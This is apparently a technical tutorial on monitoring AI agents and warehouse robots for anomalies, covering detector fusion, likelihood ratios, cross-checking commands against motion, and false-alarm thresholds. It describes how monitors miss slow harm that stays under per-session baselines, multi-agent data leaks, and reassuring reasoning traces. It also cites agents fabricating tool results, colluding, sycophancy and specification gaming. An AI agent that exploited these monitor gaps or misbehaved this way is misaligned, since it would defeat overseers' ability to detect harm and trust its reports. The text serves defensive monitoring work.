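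The LumiMAS tests offer some evidence that text helps to detect anomalies. For memory poisoning, the detector that used only performance figures had a false-alarm rate of 75%, compared with 28% for the one that used text. But the text detector found fewer of the poisoned runs, 71% compared with 80%. Text brought no improvement for indirect injection. The tests used all the text the models produced, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

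*Recursive Governance* treats a large, lasting change in an agent's written reasoning as grounds for a review, but doesn't treat stable reasoning as proof that nothing has changed, because the reasoning may not give the real cause of an action. It seems right to pay attention to alarming reasoning without letting reassuring reasoning cancel an alarm about the agent's actions. How much the reasoning reveals can also differ between models, so a monitor that depends on it must be retested after every model change.

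### What these methods tend to miss

A detector that scores each session separately can miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions a day to print shipping labels, and each session normally reads between 20 and 60 customer addresses. If the agent reads three unneeded addresses in every session, each session can stay within the normal range, but the agent collects 3,000 extra addresses a day and could cover all 200,000 customers in 67 days. The builder can look for this by tracking totals over days and weeks, for example with the cumulative sum test used for motor currents. However, if the monitor retrains on recent data every week, the extra reading soon becomes part of the baseline.

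Harm can also come from several agents whose separate traces all look normal. For instance, one agent might copy customer records to a shared folder to prepare a report, and another might upload the folder to an outside server as a backup. Wang and colleagues argue that it is sometimes more useful to analyse the messages or handovers between agents than individual agents or steps. They describe a study in which private data leaked through messages between agents although it never appeared in the final output. A monitor can find such leaks only if it links the agents' traces and follows the data from one to the next.

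An agent that uses permitted tools for the wrong purpose is perhaps the hardest case to detect. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several examples in which an agent stays within its permissions but acts against its owner's wishes. It may publish company material without an editor's review, or choose an irreversible change when a reversible one would have worked. If the agent does such things regularly, the baseline will include them as normal behaviour.

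An AI agent and an ordinary program sometimes behave the same way. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested detectors of unapproved AI agents on company computers. It paired an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of network connections, so that the two differed only in the remote service they connected to. A detector that uses behaviour alone has to flag both or neither, so it either raises a false alarm or misses the agent.

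### Stating what the agent may do

One reply to these problems is to write down the agent's authority instead of inferring it from past behaviour. As *Detecting Shadow AI* points out, whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and policy. The warehouse could set rules such as these:

- A `send_robot` command needs a successful check of the same aisle within the last 30 seconds.
- The agent may read an address only if it belongs to an order in the current batch.
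- Only the label-printing agent may send customer data outside the company, and only to the courier's server.

The first rule needs no training data and stops the swapped session before either robot moves. The second catches the slow collection of addresses on the first day, because every extra address breaks the rule. The third blocks the upload in the two-agent example, even though neither agent did anything unusual. Each alarm also comes with a clear reason.

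Rules can still produce false alarms. If a supervisor has closed an aisle to people and approved a convoy of robots, the 30-second limit may stop the robots unnecessarily. Somebody also has to update the rules whenever the work changes.

Rules can't cover everything. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* notes that owners have expectations that don't fit into a list of permissions, and *TraceAegis* argues that even extensive manual rules leave gaps. Suppose the dispatch agent starts sending half-empty robots on separate trips to the same station. Each trip is authorised and each aisle is clear, so no rule is broken. A baseline for the number of trips per order would catch the problem.

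## Combining several signals into one decision

Each detector described so far misses some failures. A wheel-current detector can't detect that a robot is crossing a closed walkway, and a detector that reads the dispatch agent's trace has no information about a jammed wheel. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through machines, concludes that no single monitoring method detects every failure. Fusion combines several modalities or detectors into one decision. It can detect more faults than the best single detector, but careless fusion can produce more false alarms than anyone can review.

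### Raw data, features or scores

A monitor can combine signals at three places. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, call them data, feature and decision fusion. In robotics, the usual terms are early, mid (or intermediate) and late fusion, as in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Suppose the arm at the packing station has a camera and a force sensor:

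- Early fusion passes the raw readings from both sensors to one detector. The feeding-robot detector by Park and colleagues works this way, with 17 signals entering one network.
- Intermediate fusion first turns each signal into features, a short list of numbers that describe it. One network might summarise the image and another the force, and a joint detector reads both summaries.
- Late fusion gives each sensor its own detector and combines only their scores or alarms.

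| | Training data | Synchronisation | If a sensor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Recordings with all sensors running together, in compatible formats | Strict: individual readings must line up | The detector receives wrong or empty input |
| Intermediate | Joint recordings, though each feature network can first learn from its own data | Moderate: the summaries must cover the same moment | Depends on whether training included missing sensors |
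| Late | Separate recordings for each detector | Loose: the scores must concern the same event | The monitor ignores the missing score and loses only what that sensor could detect |

Early fusion can use weak evidence that separate detectors would discard. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) compared early and late fusion on several views of the same road scene. For vehicles in sunshine, average precision was 0.996 with early fusion and 0.918 with late fusion. The gap was much larger for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, with 0.654 for early fusion and 0.423 for late fusion. A distant pedestrian may be too faint to detect in any single view, but detectable when one detector has all the views.

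Early and intermediate fusion are more fragile when a sensor fails. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), a system that combined camera and laser-scanner features scored 5.2 out of 100 for object detection without the scanner, because it was never trained with the scanner missing. *MambaFusion* (2026) randomly removed sensors during training, and the resulting system kept 67% of its normal score without the scanner and 85% without the camera.

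*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that fusing data from a corrupted sensor can give worse results than using one working sensor alone. When sensors failed, giving less weight to unreliable image features limited the loss to 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for another fusion method.

Late fusion is the easiest place to start for the warehouse. A force sensor with hundreds of readings a second and a dispatch session with seven tool calls have no natural common time step, and late fusion doesn't need one. The two detectors can also learn from different data, so one trained on a week of recordings from a new sensor can be combined with a trace detector trained on months of sessions. When an alarm goes off, the supervisor can find out which detector caused it.

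Late fusion loses some links between signals. A grinding noise may be normal while a robot's lift is moving and abnormal while the lift is still. A sound detector with no information about the lift has to either accept the noise in both cases or raise false alarms whenever the lift moves.

### Any detector, or several in agreement

The simplest way to combine alarms is to count them. An any-of rule raises the alarm if at least one detector does, and an all-of rule requires every detector to agree. Suppose each detector raises a false alarm in 1% of normal sessions and detects 90% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. With five detectors, the any-of rule has a false-alarm rate of

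1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

For the dispatch agent's 10,000 sessions, that means about 490 false alarms a day, compared with 100 for one detector. If the warehouse instead uses two detectors and requires both to agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01² = 0.01%, or one false alarm a day. But the detection rate also falls, from 90% to 0.9² = 81%.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 90% |
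| Either of two | 2% | 99% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 81% |
| Any of five | 4.9% | Over 99.99% |
| At least two of five | 0.1% | 99.95% |
| All of five | Practically zero | 59% |

The table favours "at least two of five" on the assumption that every detector has a 90% chance of detecting every fault. That assumption doesn't hold for a fault such as packing film wrapped round an axle, which raises the wheel current but doesn't change the agent's trace. If only one of the five detectors can notice a fault, the two-of-five rule catches it only when another detector raises a false alarm at the same time, so the detection rate falls to about 3.5%.

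Requiring detectors to agree is therefore useful when they cover the same faults, while letting any one of them raise an alarm suits detectors that cover different faults. The warehouse could require the current and sound detectors to agree on a worn bearing, and still let the trace detector raise an alarm alone.

An any-of rule also needs stricter thresholds. Keeping the total false-alarm rate at 1% limits each of the five detectors to 0.2%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the stricter threshold lowers each detector's detection rate from 90% to about 77%.

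*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested an any-of rule on learned robot policies. One detector checks the current camera image. The other predicts the features of a future image from the robot's planned movement and checks those. One test monitored OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in simulation and counted a missed failure as an alarm at 100% of the run. The combined monitor's first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 45% and 41% for the separate detectors. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, at 0.770 compared with 0.764 for the better detector, so the main gain was earlier alarms. With another policy, balanced accuracy rose from 0.838 to 0.865. However, both detectors use the same camera, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both at once.

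### Weighing the evidence

Counting alarms treats a score just above the threshold like one far above it. A likelihood ratio keeps the difference:

*L* = *P*(score | bad session) / *P*(score | normal session)

A ratio of 20 means that the score is 20 times as common in bad sessions as in normal ones. If the signals are independent within each group, their ratios multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

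Suppose the dispatch agent sends robot 12 down an aisle. The robot's camera detector produces a score with a ratio of 20, its force sensor one with a ratio of 5, and the agent's trace one with a ratio of 2. The product is 200. One session in 2,000 is bad, so the odds before the evidence are 1 to 1,999. Afterwards they are 200 to 1,999, which is a probability of

200 / (200 + 1,999) ≈ 9%

Three signals that all point to trouble still leave a 91% chance that the session is normal, because bad sessions are so rare.

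A builder needs examples of both kinds to estimate the ratios. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) describes a simple method for detecting people with several sensors. The researchers ran each sensor's detector on a small set of samples with a person present and another without, and made a histogram of the scores for each set. Dividing the first histogram by the second gives the likelihood ratio for any score. They then took logarithms of the ratios to avoid very large and very small numbers. In the warehouse example, the logarithms are 3.0, 1.6 and 0.7, which add up to 5.3.

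Small samples make extreme ratios unreliable. If none of 200 normal sessions had a score in the highest range, the method divides by zero and treats one high score as proof that a session is abnormal. The builder should merge sparse ranges or cap the ratio.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has a likelihood ratio of 90 when it raises an alarm and about 0.1 when it doesn't, so if one of two such detectors raises an alarm and the other doesn't, the combined ratio is about 9. If a detector with the same false-alarm rate finds only 10% of bad sessions, the absence of an alarm has a ratio of 0.91 and barely changes the odds. A broken sensor should contribute a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

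A likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed signals are under abnormal and normal behaviour. If those probabilities are correct, raising an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold misses no more bad cases than any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from 1933. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses it in a study of AI agents that secretly cooperate. In practice, the weak point is usually the assumption that the signals are independent.

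### When one cause affects several signals

Suppose robot 12 drives over a raised joint in the floor. The bump blurs the camera image and jolts the force sensor, so both detectors produce high scores in response to the same harmless event.

The ratios of 20 and 5 might come from these frequencies:

| | Bad sessions | Normal sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High camera score | 60% | 3% | 20 |
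| High force score | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Both, if independent | 30% | 0.3% | 100 |
| Both, with the floor joint | 30% | 1.5% | 20 |

In the last row, half of the normal sessions with a high camera score also have a high force score, because the floor joint causes both. The true combined ratio for the two sensors is then 20, so the force sensor adds nothing to the camera's evidence. Multiplying by the trace's ratio of 2 gives 40 instead of 200, and the probability of a bad session is 2% instead of 9%. If the joint produced a high force score in 80% of those normal sessions, the combined ratio for the two sensors would fall to 12.5. The jolt would then be slight evidence that the session is normal, because it would point to the floor joint.

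Shared causes of false alarms also weaken the all-of rule. If two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 0.3 percentage points of that comes from bumps that trigger both, requiring both to agree still leaves a rate of about 0.3%. That is 30 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent.

For *ProvICS*, Shibbir and Tosh (2026) built an industrial testbed in which a real controller ran a simulated chemical reactor. They recorded 48 hours of normal operation and 22 hours that included 32 labelled attack events. Their detectors used program activity on the computers, control messages on the network, and physical readings such as pressure and flow.

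| Detector | Attack events detected (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Program activity | 24 |
| Control messages | 22 |
| Physical readings | 17 |
| Any of the three, with separate thresholds | 29 |
| Sum of the three scores | 32 |

The false-alarm rate on normal data was 1.3% for the any-of rule and 1.4% for the others, so fusion seemed to find every attack without causing more false alarms.

*Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) then reanalysed the data with simpler detectors. The normal data and the attacks came from separate recordings, and the digital records differed between the two even before the first attack. Scores from those records separated this attack-free period from normal operation with an AUC of 0.944 to 0.998, whereas a detector that responded only to attacks should have scored about 0.5. Something other than the labelled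 attacks, perhaps a different operating state, had raised several scores at once.

Adding the digital scores together made this worse. When the researchers compared attacks with quiet periods from the same recording, the AUC of the summed digital scores fell by up to 0.54. Adding the physical readings improved the ranking, but the combined monitor stayed in alarm for 93–95% of the time outside the labelled attacks, and one alarm lasted 3.8 hours. The monitor caught 96% of the attacks if any overlap with an alarm counted as a detection, but 12% if each alarm could count for only one attack.

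Ozbek and colleagues used different detectors from the original study, and some of the quiet periods may contain after-effects of attacks, so their figures don't directly correct the original ones. The figures still show that a combined score can look excellent because several signals pick up the same irrelevant difference. The physical readings found the fewest attacks in the original study but separated attacks from quiet periods best in this comparison.

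A builder can reduce the problem by counting how often high scores occur together in normal data and using that joint frequency instead of the product. Recording the shared cause also helps. For example, a monitor with a map of the floor joints can compare a bump at one joint with earlier crossings of the same joint. The builder can also group detectors that use the same camera and include only the group's highest score in the product.

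Another option is to combine p-values, where a detector's p-value is the share of normal cases that score at least as high as the current one. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses rules for averaging p-values that preserve the false-alarm guarantee. For example, multiplying the smallest of three p-values by three keeps this guarantee however strongly the detectors are correlated. The camera and force scores above have p-values of 0.03 and 0.10, so if the trace's p-value is above 0.03, the result is 0.09 and a monitor with a 1% threshold raises no alarm. Real faults therefore need stronger evidence to trigger an alarm. The guarantee fails if normal behaviour has changed since the builder collected the data, as may have happened between the two industrial recordings.

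### Following the more confident detector

A monitor can also choose one detector at each moment instead of adding up the evidence from several. The mixture-of-experts detector that Willibald and colleagues presented in 2025 chooses between ConditionNET, the small vision-language model that checks camera images, and a force-and-motion model like the one in the crate experiment.

The force-and-motion model calculates ε, the current deviation divided by the largest one in comparable training data. A value above 1 means an anomaly, and the confidence in the verdict is

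*C* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α|ε − 1|))

where α is a setting chosen by the builder. The confidence is 50% at the threshold and rises as the deviation moves away from it in either direction.

ConditionNET estimates whether the scene matches the state before the action, the state after it, or neither. The researchers specify which states are acceptable at each stage of the movement. For example, an empty glass is acceptable when pouring starts but is an anomaly once pouring should have finished. If the most likely state isn't acceptable, the model reports an anomaly, and its confidence is the total probability of the unacceptable states. If the most likely state is acceptable, the model's confidence is that state's probability divided by the number of acceptable states. This division lowers the model's influence during transitions, when its prediction often fluctuates.

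The monitor uses the result from the more confident model. Suppose α is 5 and ConditionNET detects no anomaly, with 80% confidence. If ε is 1.4, the force-and-motion model detects an anomaly with 88% confidence, so the monitor raises an alarm. If ε is 1.1, the force-and-motion model's confidence is only 62%, so the monitor uses ConditionNET's result and raises no alarm.

The tests covered gripping a box and pouring juice. F1 here is measured frame by frame, and a negative delay means the alarm came before the anomaly was visible.

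| Task | Detector | F1 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping | Combined | 88.3% | 0.47 s |
| | Force and motion | 87.4% | 1.20 s |
| | ConditionNET | 81.6% | 1.23 s |
| Pouring | Combined | 87.2% | −0.3 s |
| | Force and motion | 83.3% | −0.4 s |
| | ConditionNET | 70.2% | 0.4 s |

The reported 60% cut in detection delay applies only to gripping. ConditionNET was quicker when the gripper missed the box, and the force-and-motion model was quicker when forces were abnormal, so combining them gave a shorter average delay than either model alone. In pouring, the combination was slightly slower than the force-and-motion model, which could already detect that the robot was tilting the bottle outside the usual area.

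Combining the models still improved accuracy on the pouring task. ConditionNET overrode a false alarm early in one run. It also detected juice dripping down the bottle, which the other model missed, but in that run the combined detector also raised a false alarm when both models had low confidence.

The pouring test consisted of 27 failed runs and no successful ones, so it can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate in normal work. The gripping test was more balanced, with 47 successful and 35 failed movements. Neither test compared the method with a simple rule that raises an alarm when any one signal is abnormal, which might have reduced the delay just as much.

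Choosing by confidence also assumes that the two confidence values mean the same thing. One comes from a neural network's probabilities and the other from a formula with an adjustable α. Doubling α makes the rule choose the force-and-motion model's verdict in more disagreements without making that model more accurate. Before using such a rule, a builder should check that each model's 80%-confidence verdicts are right about 80% of the time. Even then, a wrong verdict given with high confidence by one model can override a correct alarm from the other.

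### What an extra signal adds

More signals don't always help. Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction*, present MADRI, an intermediate-fusion detector for a robot that takes a cup from a person, puts it down and later hands it back. It combines three inputs:

- 768 features from each short video clip, produced by a network that the researchers trained to recognise stages of the task;
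- readings from the robot's own sensors, including the torque in its joints;
- a scene graph, which lists the people and objects in the clip and the relationships between them.

An autoencoder reconstructs the combined list. The researchers recorded six people doing the task 12 times each. Of the 72 recordings, 17 contained failures that happened naturally, such as a dropped cup or a collision.

They then compared four versions of the detector: video alone, video with the robot's sensors, video with the scene graph, and all three. Adding the sensor data gave the clearest improvement. In one failure, when the robot reached its joint limits, the error rose more clearly with torque data than with video alone. In another recording, adding the sensor data removed brief spikes that could have caused false alarms.

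The scene graph made the results worse. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest this was because the software that produced the graphs performed poorly and the recorded failures had little to do with relationships between objects. Such an input gives the autoencoder more to reconstruct and adds errors unrelated to the fault.

The study supports adding joint torque, but it doesn't show how well MADRI would work live. It reports the comparison only as ROC curves, without figures for the area under them. For each recording, the researchers tried every threshold and kept the one with the best F1. Choosing a threshold this way requires the correct labels and the complete recording, which a monitor doesn't have while the robot is moving. Each clip also covers about two seconds, which delays any alarm.

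*Physic-HM* (2025) reports a similar comparison for industrial production. Images alone gave an AUC of 0.870, adding video raised it to 0.875, and adding sound raised it to 0.900. The effect of adding sensor readings depended on how the network used them. Joining them to the other features lowered the AUC to 0.893, while using them to adjust how the network processed the other signals raised it to 0.907.

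### Comparing commands with motion

A monitor can also check whether two records agree. A command log and a motion log cover the same job, and a contradiction between them can reveal a fault that neither shows alone.

Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, built such a check for a small wheeled robot with three sensors: an indoor positioning system, wheel counters and a laser scanner. It works in four steps:

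1. The monitor keeps a copy of the wheel speeds that the robot's planning software ordered.
2. It assumes that one sensor is sound and uses a motion model to work out which wheel speeds the robot actually produced.
3. It predicts what the other sensors should read and compares the prediction with their readings.
4. It repeats this with each sensor as the trusted one and keeps the most likely explanation.

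If the commanded and actual wheel speeds differ, something has interfered with the motors. A sensor is suspect if its reading differs from the prediction. This method needs only one accurate sensor, whereas simple voting would fail if two of the three sensors gave the same wrong position.

The researchers ran 20 experiments, 11 of them with attacks such as a jammed wheel, altered wheel commands or a false position. The average false-alarm and miss rates were both below 1% of time steps. The average delay was 0.35 seconds for attacks on sensors and 0.61 seconds for attacks on the motors. The researchers chose the detector's settings using the same 20 experiments, so results might be worse at a new site. The reported false-alarm rate, 0.86% of time steps, would mean about 310 false alarms an hour for a warehouse robot scored 10 times a second. Many of the errors occurred just as an attack started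 or stopped, so the rate in ordinary driving could be lower.

In the warehouse, the same idea can connect the dispatch agent's commands with the robots' movements. Suppose the agent orders robot 12 to carry an 18-kilogram tote from aisle 7 to bay 4:

| Record | Content | Taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| Command log | Robot 12, 18 kg tote, aisle 7 to bay 4; reply "done" | Like thousands of other commands |
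| Motion log | Smooth trip from aisle 7 to bay 4, load 0 kg, wheel current 3.1 amps | Normal for an empty robot |

The motion detector raises no alarm because robots often drive empty, and the trace detector raises none because the command was ordinary and the reply reported success. Together, the records show that the robot left without its tote, which may be hanging half off a shelf. Even if the load sensor is faulty, the wheel current is evidence that the tote is missing. The forecast current with an 18-kilogram tote is 5.0 amps with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the measured current is 3.8 standard deviations below that.

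The monitor can make this comparison because the command's identifier appears in both logs. It can also use the identifier to look for commands with no resulting movement, movements with no matching command, and robots that stop at the wrong bay. Each comparison needs its own record of normal exceptions, such as a robot waiting for a person to pass or going to a charger because its battery is low. Misaligned clocks can also make the logs appear to contradict each other.

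Physical records are especially useful when an agent reports work it never did. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that used only the records agents already produce. On three open-weight models, its decisions to withhold an answer were no more accurate than random ones. The monitor also couldn't detect an invented result when the agent had made no tool call, because it had no record to compare with the claim. If the dispatch agent reports that robot 31 has cleared an aisle, the robot's position log can show that it never left its dock.

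Agreement between the records doesn't prove that the action was right. If the agent sends a robot across the closed walkway and the robot obeys, the command and the motion still match. Guo and colleagues similarly assume that the planning software is trustworthy and look for interference after it issues the command.

Two records can agree because they share the same error. If the agent and the robot use the same wrong floor map, both may record that the robot reached bay 4 when it is at bay 5. A ceiling camera that doesn't use the map could reveal the mistake.

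### Evidence on joining agent traces with physical sensors

No published study appears to have measured how well a monitor detects anomalies when it combines a language-model agent's trace with sensor readings from the machines the agent directs. Existing research covers parts of the problem.

*ProvICS* joins digital and physical records, and the wheeled-robot study compares commands with real motion, but neither involves a language-model agent. AgentSight, a tool described in *guardscope* (2026), matches a language model's traffic with operating-system events, so both records are digital.

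Other work on agents that control machines mostly checks planned actions against rules. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks that can stop a robot from mixing dangerous chemicals. *ProbGuard* (2025) predicts whether an agent is heading for an unsafe state and adds less than 50 milliseconds of delay for embodied agents. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reviews several similar systems, including one whose developers tested its rules on a robot arm.

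*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to a cross-check. The researchers asked a robot directed by a language model what it was doing and compared its answers with the true state of its plan. This tests whether the robot's account is accurate, but doesn't check it against an independent sensor.

The argument for combining the two kinds of record is therefore based on related systems and on examples like the missing tote. A warehouse that combines them has no published detection or false-alarm rates to plan with, so it has to measure both rates on its own sessions and robots.

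## Setting the alarm threshold and estimating false alarms

The fraction of a detector's alarms that are real depends on its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are actually bad.

### How many alarms are real

If *b* is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are bad and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the normal sessions that raise one.

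Five of the dispatch agent's 10,000 daily sessions are bad. Suppose its detector catches 95% of bad sessions and falsely flags 1% of normal ones. On an average day it raises 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 real alarms and 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones. Only about 4.5% of the alarms are real, so a supervisor has to open about 22 to find one bad session.

A better detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught every bad session, precision would rise only to 4.8%. A lower false-alarm rate makes much more difference:

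| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 32% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 83% |

A precision of one half therefore needs a false-alarm rate near 0.05%.

Axelsson (1999) brought this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is the common habit of ignoring the base rate. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in 10 records each, or 20 records in total. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 2%. Axelsson assumed these frequencies and didn't measure them. But whatever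 the exact values, the false-alarm rate limits how useful the detector can be as long as intrusions are rare.

The base rate is hard to measure for the same reason. If the warehouse reviewed 1,000 random sessions, it would have a 61% chance of finding no bad ones. A builder should therefore calculate precision for several plausible base rates. With one bad session a day instead of five, the detector above would have a precision of 0.9%.

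### Time between false alarms

The robots produce about 23 million scores a day. If one normal score in a million exceeded the threshold and each such score raised a separate alarm, the fleet would have about 23 false alarms a day.

But successive scores aren't independent. Two-second windows that move forward by a tenth of a second share 95% of their data, so a jolt that pushes one score over the threshold usually pushes the next few over it too. The 23 high scores might come from two jolts, with about a dozen scores each, which a supervisor would count as two false alarms.

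It is therefore better to merge high scores that lie close together into one alarm and report the time between false alarms:

time between false alarms = hours of normal operation / number of false alarms

The 40 robots work 640 robot-hours a day, so 23 separate false alarms a day means one every 28 robot-hours, and two a day means one every 320. Measuring the robot-hours between false alarms also makes it possible to compare detectors that score at different rates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per score, a detector that scores 100 times a second produces 36 high scores an hour, while a detector that scores once a second produces about one every three hours.

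For software agents, the false-alarm rate can be much higher per session than per step, as with the classifier in *AgentDecept*. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if errors are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a 10-step task and 64% in a 20-step task. If they aren't independent, the chance for 10 steps can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

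### Choosing a threshold from costs

A lower threshold catches more bad sessions but also raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a false alarm costs the warehouse $5 for six minutes of a supervisor's time, and a missed bad session costs $400 on average. The detection rates below are invented but plausible for one detector at five thresholds.

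| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms a day | Missed a day | Daily cost | Daily cost if a miss costs $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98% | 305 | 0.1 | $1,540 | $1,900 |
| 1% | 95% | 105 | 0.25 | $600 | **$1,500** |
| 0.3% | 88% | 34 | 0.6 | **$390** | $2,550 |
| 0.1% | 78% | 14 | 1.1 | $490 | $4,450 |
| 0.05% | 70% | 8 | 1.5 | $625 | $6,025 |

At $400 a miss, the cheapest setting has a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. At $4,000 a miss, a rate of 1% is cheaper. A precision of one half is hard to reach because raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms to 0.05% also reduces the detection rate to 70%. Precision is then 41% (last row), not the 49% in the earlier table. To keep detection at 95% at that false-alarm rate, the warehouse would need a better detector.

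The same reasoning applies to a single session. If *p* is the probability that it is bad, an alarm is worth raising when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For $5 and $400, that is 1.2%. An alarm can therefore be worth its cost even though it is almost certainly false.

The number of alarms people can review also limits the false-alarm rate. If the supervisors have time for 40 alarms a day, the detector can raise about 35 false ones, which allows a rate of 0.35%. The 1% setting would take over 10 hours of review a day. If misses are so expensive that the warehouse needs this setting anyway, it has to pay for more review time, filter the alarms in stages or improve the detector. Raising the threshold until the alarms fit the schedule would save review time but cause more misses. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting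 on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

An alarm that comes too late should count as a miss in this calculation. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from the first steps of an agent's run whether it will fail. They set the threshold so that 10% of successful runs raised a false alarm, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day in the warehouse. Averaged over several warning horizons, the network detected 56–93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods detected 81–100% of failed runs on three of the four benchmarks, but their alerts came just before the runs ended.

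A builder should also compare detectors at the false-alarm rate the site can tolerate, because AUC averages over many thresholds, including ones nobody would use. In one of Gao's experiments, a different training objective lowered AUC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at a 10% false-alarm limit from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a version for a 5% limit made detection worse.

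### Misses and false alarms in language-model monitors

Language models that judge behaviour face the same trade-off. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 of them on 3,010 samples. The samples form 1,505 pairs, each with a harmless response and one that misbehaves. There are three categories of misbehaviour:

- safety and permission violations, such as insecure code (1,172 samples);
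- sycophancy and bias, where a misleading hint makes a model abandon a correct answer (962 samples);
- specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how someone checks its work (876 samples).

The researchers tried to make sure the labels were right. They kept a sycophancy case only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint, and they required two experts to agree on specification gaming cases.

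Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The prompt also affected the results. A direct prompt asked only for a verdict, an evidence prompt also asked for supporting quotations, and a prompt with examples showed the model some labelled cases first. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Direct | Evidence | With examples |
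|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Asking the monitor to quote evidence reduced misses in all four models. It raised false alarms in three of them and lowered them in the fourth, Qwen3-14B. Yang and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes a monitor read too much into harmless text.

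Half of the benchmark's samples are bad, a much larger share than in the warehouse, so precision would be far lower in practice than on the benchmark. Qwen3-14B with examples in its prompt would have a precision of 71% on the benchmark. At the warehouse's base rate, the same error rates would produce about 2,900 false alarms and 3.5 true alarms a day, a precision of 0.12%.

The real figure for routine dispatch sessions could be much better. Many of the harmless samples answer prompts that the researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes them harder to judge than a typical stock query. The four models also date from 2024 and 2025, and most were cheap.

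Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour mainly helped it detect that kind. Training a small Qwen model on insecure code cut its miss rate for such code from 59% to zero, with false alarms on 3% of harmless code. But the trained model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophancy questions produced few misses in almost every category, but false-alarm rates were between 64% and 93%.

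The builder can prompt the model for an anomaly score from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict, which makes the threshold adjustable. The score doesn't have to be a correct probability, because the builder can set the threshold from the scores of normal sessions.

### Conformal calibration, step by step

Conformal calibration turns a chosen false-alarm rate into a threshold, using only normal runs. It works with any detector that stays fixed after training. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the method behind these steps:

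1. Divide the normal runs into a training set and a calibration set. Train the detector on the first and then leave it unchanged.
2. Score every run in the calibration set. Suppose there are *n* = 199.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a target false-alarm rate α, calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α) and round up. For a target of 1%, *k* = 200 × 0.99 = 198.
5. Use the 198th smallest score as the threshold and raise an alarm on any new run that scores higher.

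If a new normal run comes from the same conditions as the 199 calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 198th calibration score only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/200 = 1%.

The method can also give each run a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

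Suppose the three highest calibration scores are 6.9, 7.7 and 9.2, and the threshold is 7.7. If a new session scores 8.3, one calibration score is higher, so *p* = 2/200 = 1% and the monitor raises an alarm. If it scores 7.0, two are higher, so *p* = 3/200 = 1.5% and there is no alarm.

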